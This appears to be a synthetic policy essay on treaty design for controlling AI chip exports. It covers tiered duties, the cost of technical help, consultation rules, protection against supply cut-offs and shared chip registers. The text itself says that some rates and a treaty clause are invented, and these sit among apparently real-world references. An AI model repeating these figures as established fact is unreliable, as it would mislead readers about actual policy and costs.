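Duties could depend on how many chips a country has. A state with 1,000 modern chips could at worst divert about 2,500 H100-equivalents, less than 0.4% of the estimated number already smuggled into China. It could start by registering its chips and reporting any losses, add licences for re-exports after two years, and accept continuous monitoring only once it had, say, 10,000 chips. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but that would be too long for chips that lose most of their value in a few years. Smugglers could still divert chips through a hundred lightly supervised countries at once, so suppliers would need to be able to compare those countries' registers.

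Technical help would cost little compared with what suppliers lose through diversion. At the invented rate of $3 million per country a year, supporting 50 countries would cost $150 million a year, or three fifths of the amount announced for the Pax Silica Fund. Suppliers should pay much of this because they gain most from the controls. A regional centre would need less help per chip, and its members could share one team of auditors.

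Suppliers are unlikely to let buyers outvote them on security, but they could consult them. A treaty could require suppliers to publish proposed standards 60 days in advance, answer objections in writing and leave the rules unchanged for two years except in an emergency. The two-year rule would help buyers with little money, who could otherwise have to replace a new monitoring system the next year.

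Protection against a sudden cut-off is probably what buyers need most. India received only an oral assurance. An invented treaty clause might run:

> A supplying Party may suspend deliveries or computing time only after 90 days' notice and a hearing. If it has evidence of diversion, it may suspend deliveries at once for up to 30 days while a joint panel examines the evidence.

The exception matters to suppliers because, at the 100,000 chips a year reported for G42, a buyer caught diverting chips would otherwise receive another 25,000 during the notice period. The clause matters even more to countries that rent, since their public services could stop at once. It would still depend on the United States obeying the panel. Buyers could reduce that risk by keeping copies of their data and models at home, along with enough chips to run essential services.

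Compatible rules would help countries that want to deal with both the American and Chinese camps. Without them, Kazakhstan could keep American chips in one data centre, under American reporting rules, and Chinese hardware in another, but this would be expensive for a small country. Splitting a 1,000-chip cluster in two could double the compliance bill to $6 million a year, or 24% of the original running cost. A common format for chip registers and incident reports would be cheaper, and the United States and China could accept it without trusting each other's inspectors.

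Shared formats would not settle a political demand that governments choose sides. If the State Department sends its letter, it could list the specific WAICO duties it considers incompatible with Pax Silica. Governments could then ask WAICO's Council for an exemption from those duties instead of leaving one of the groups.
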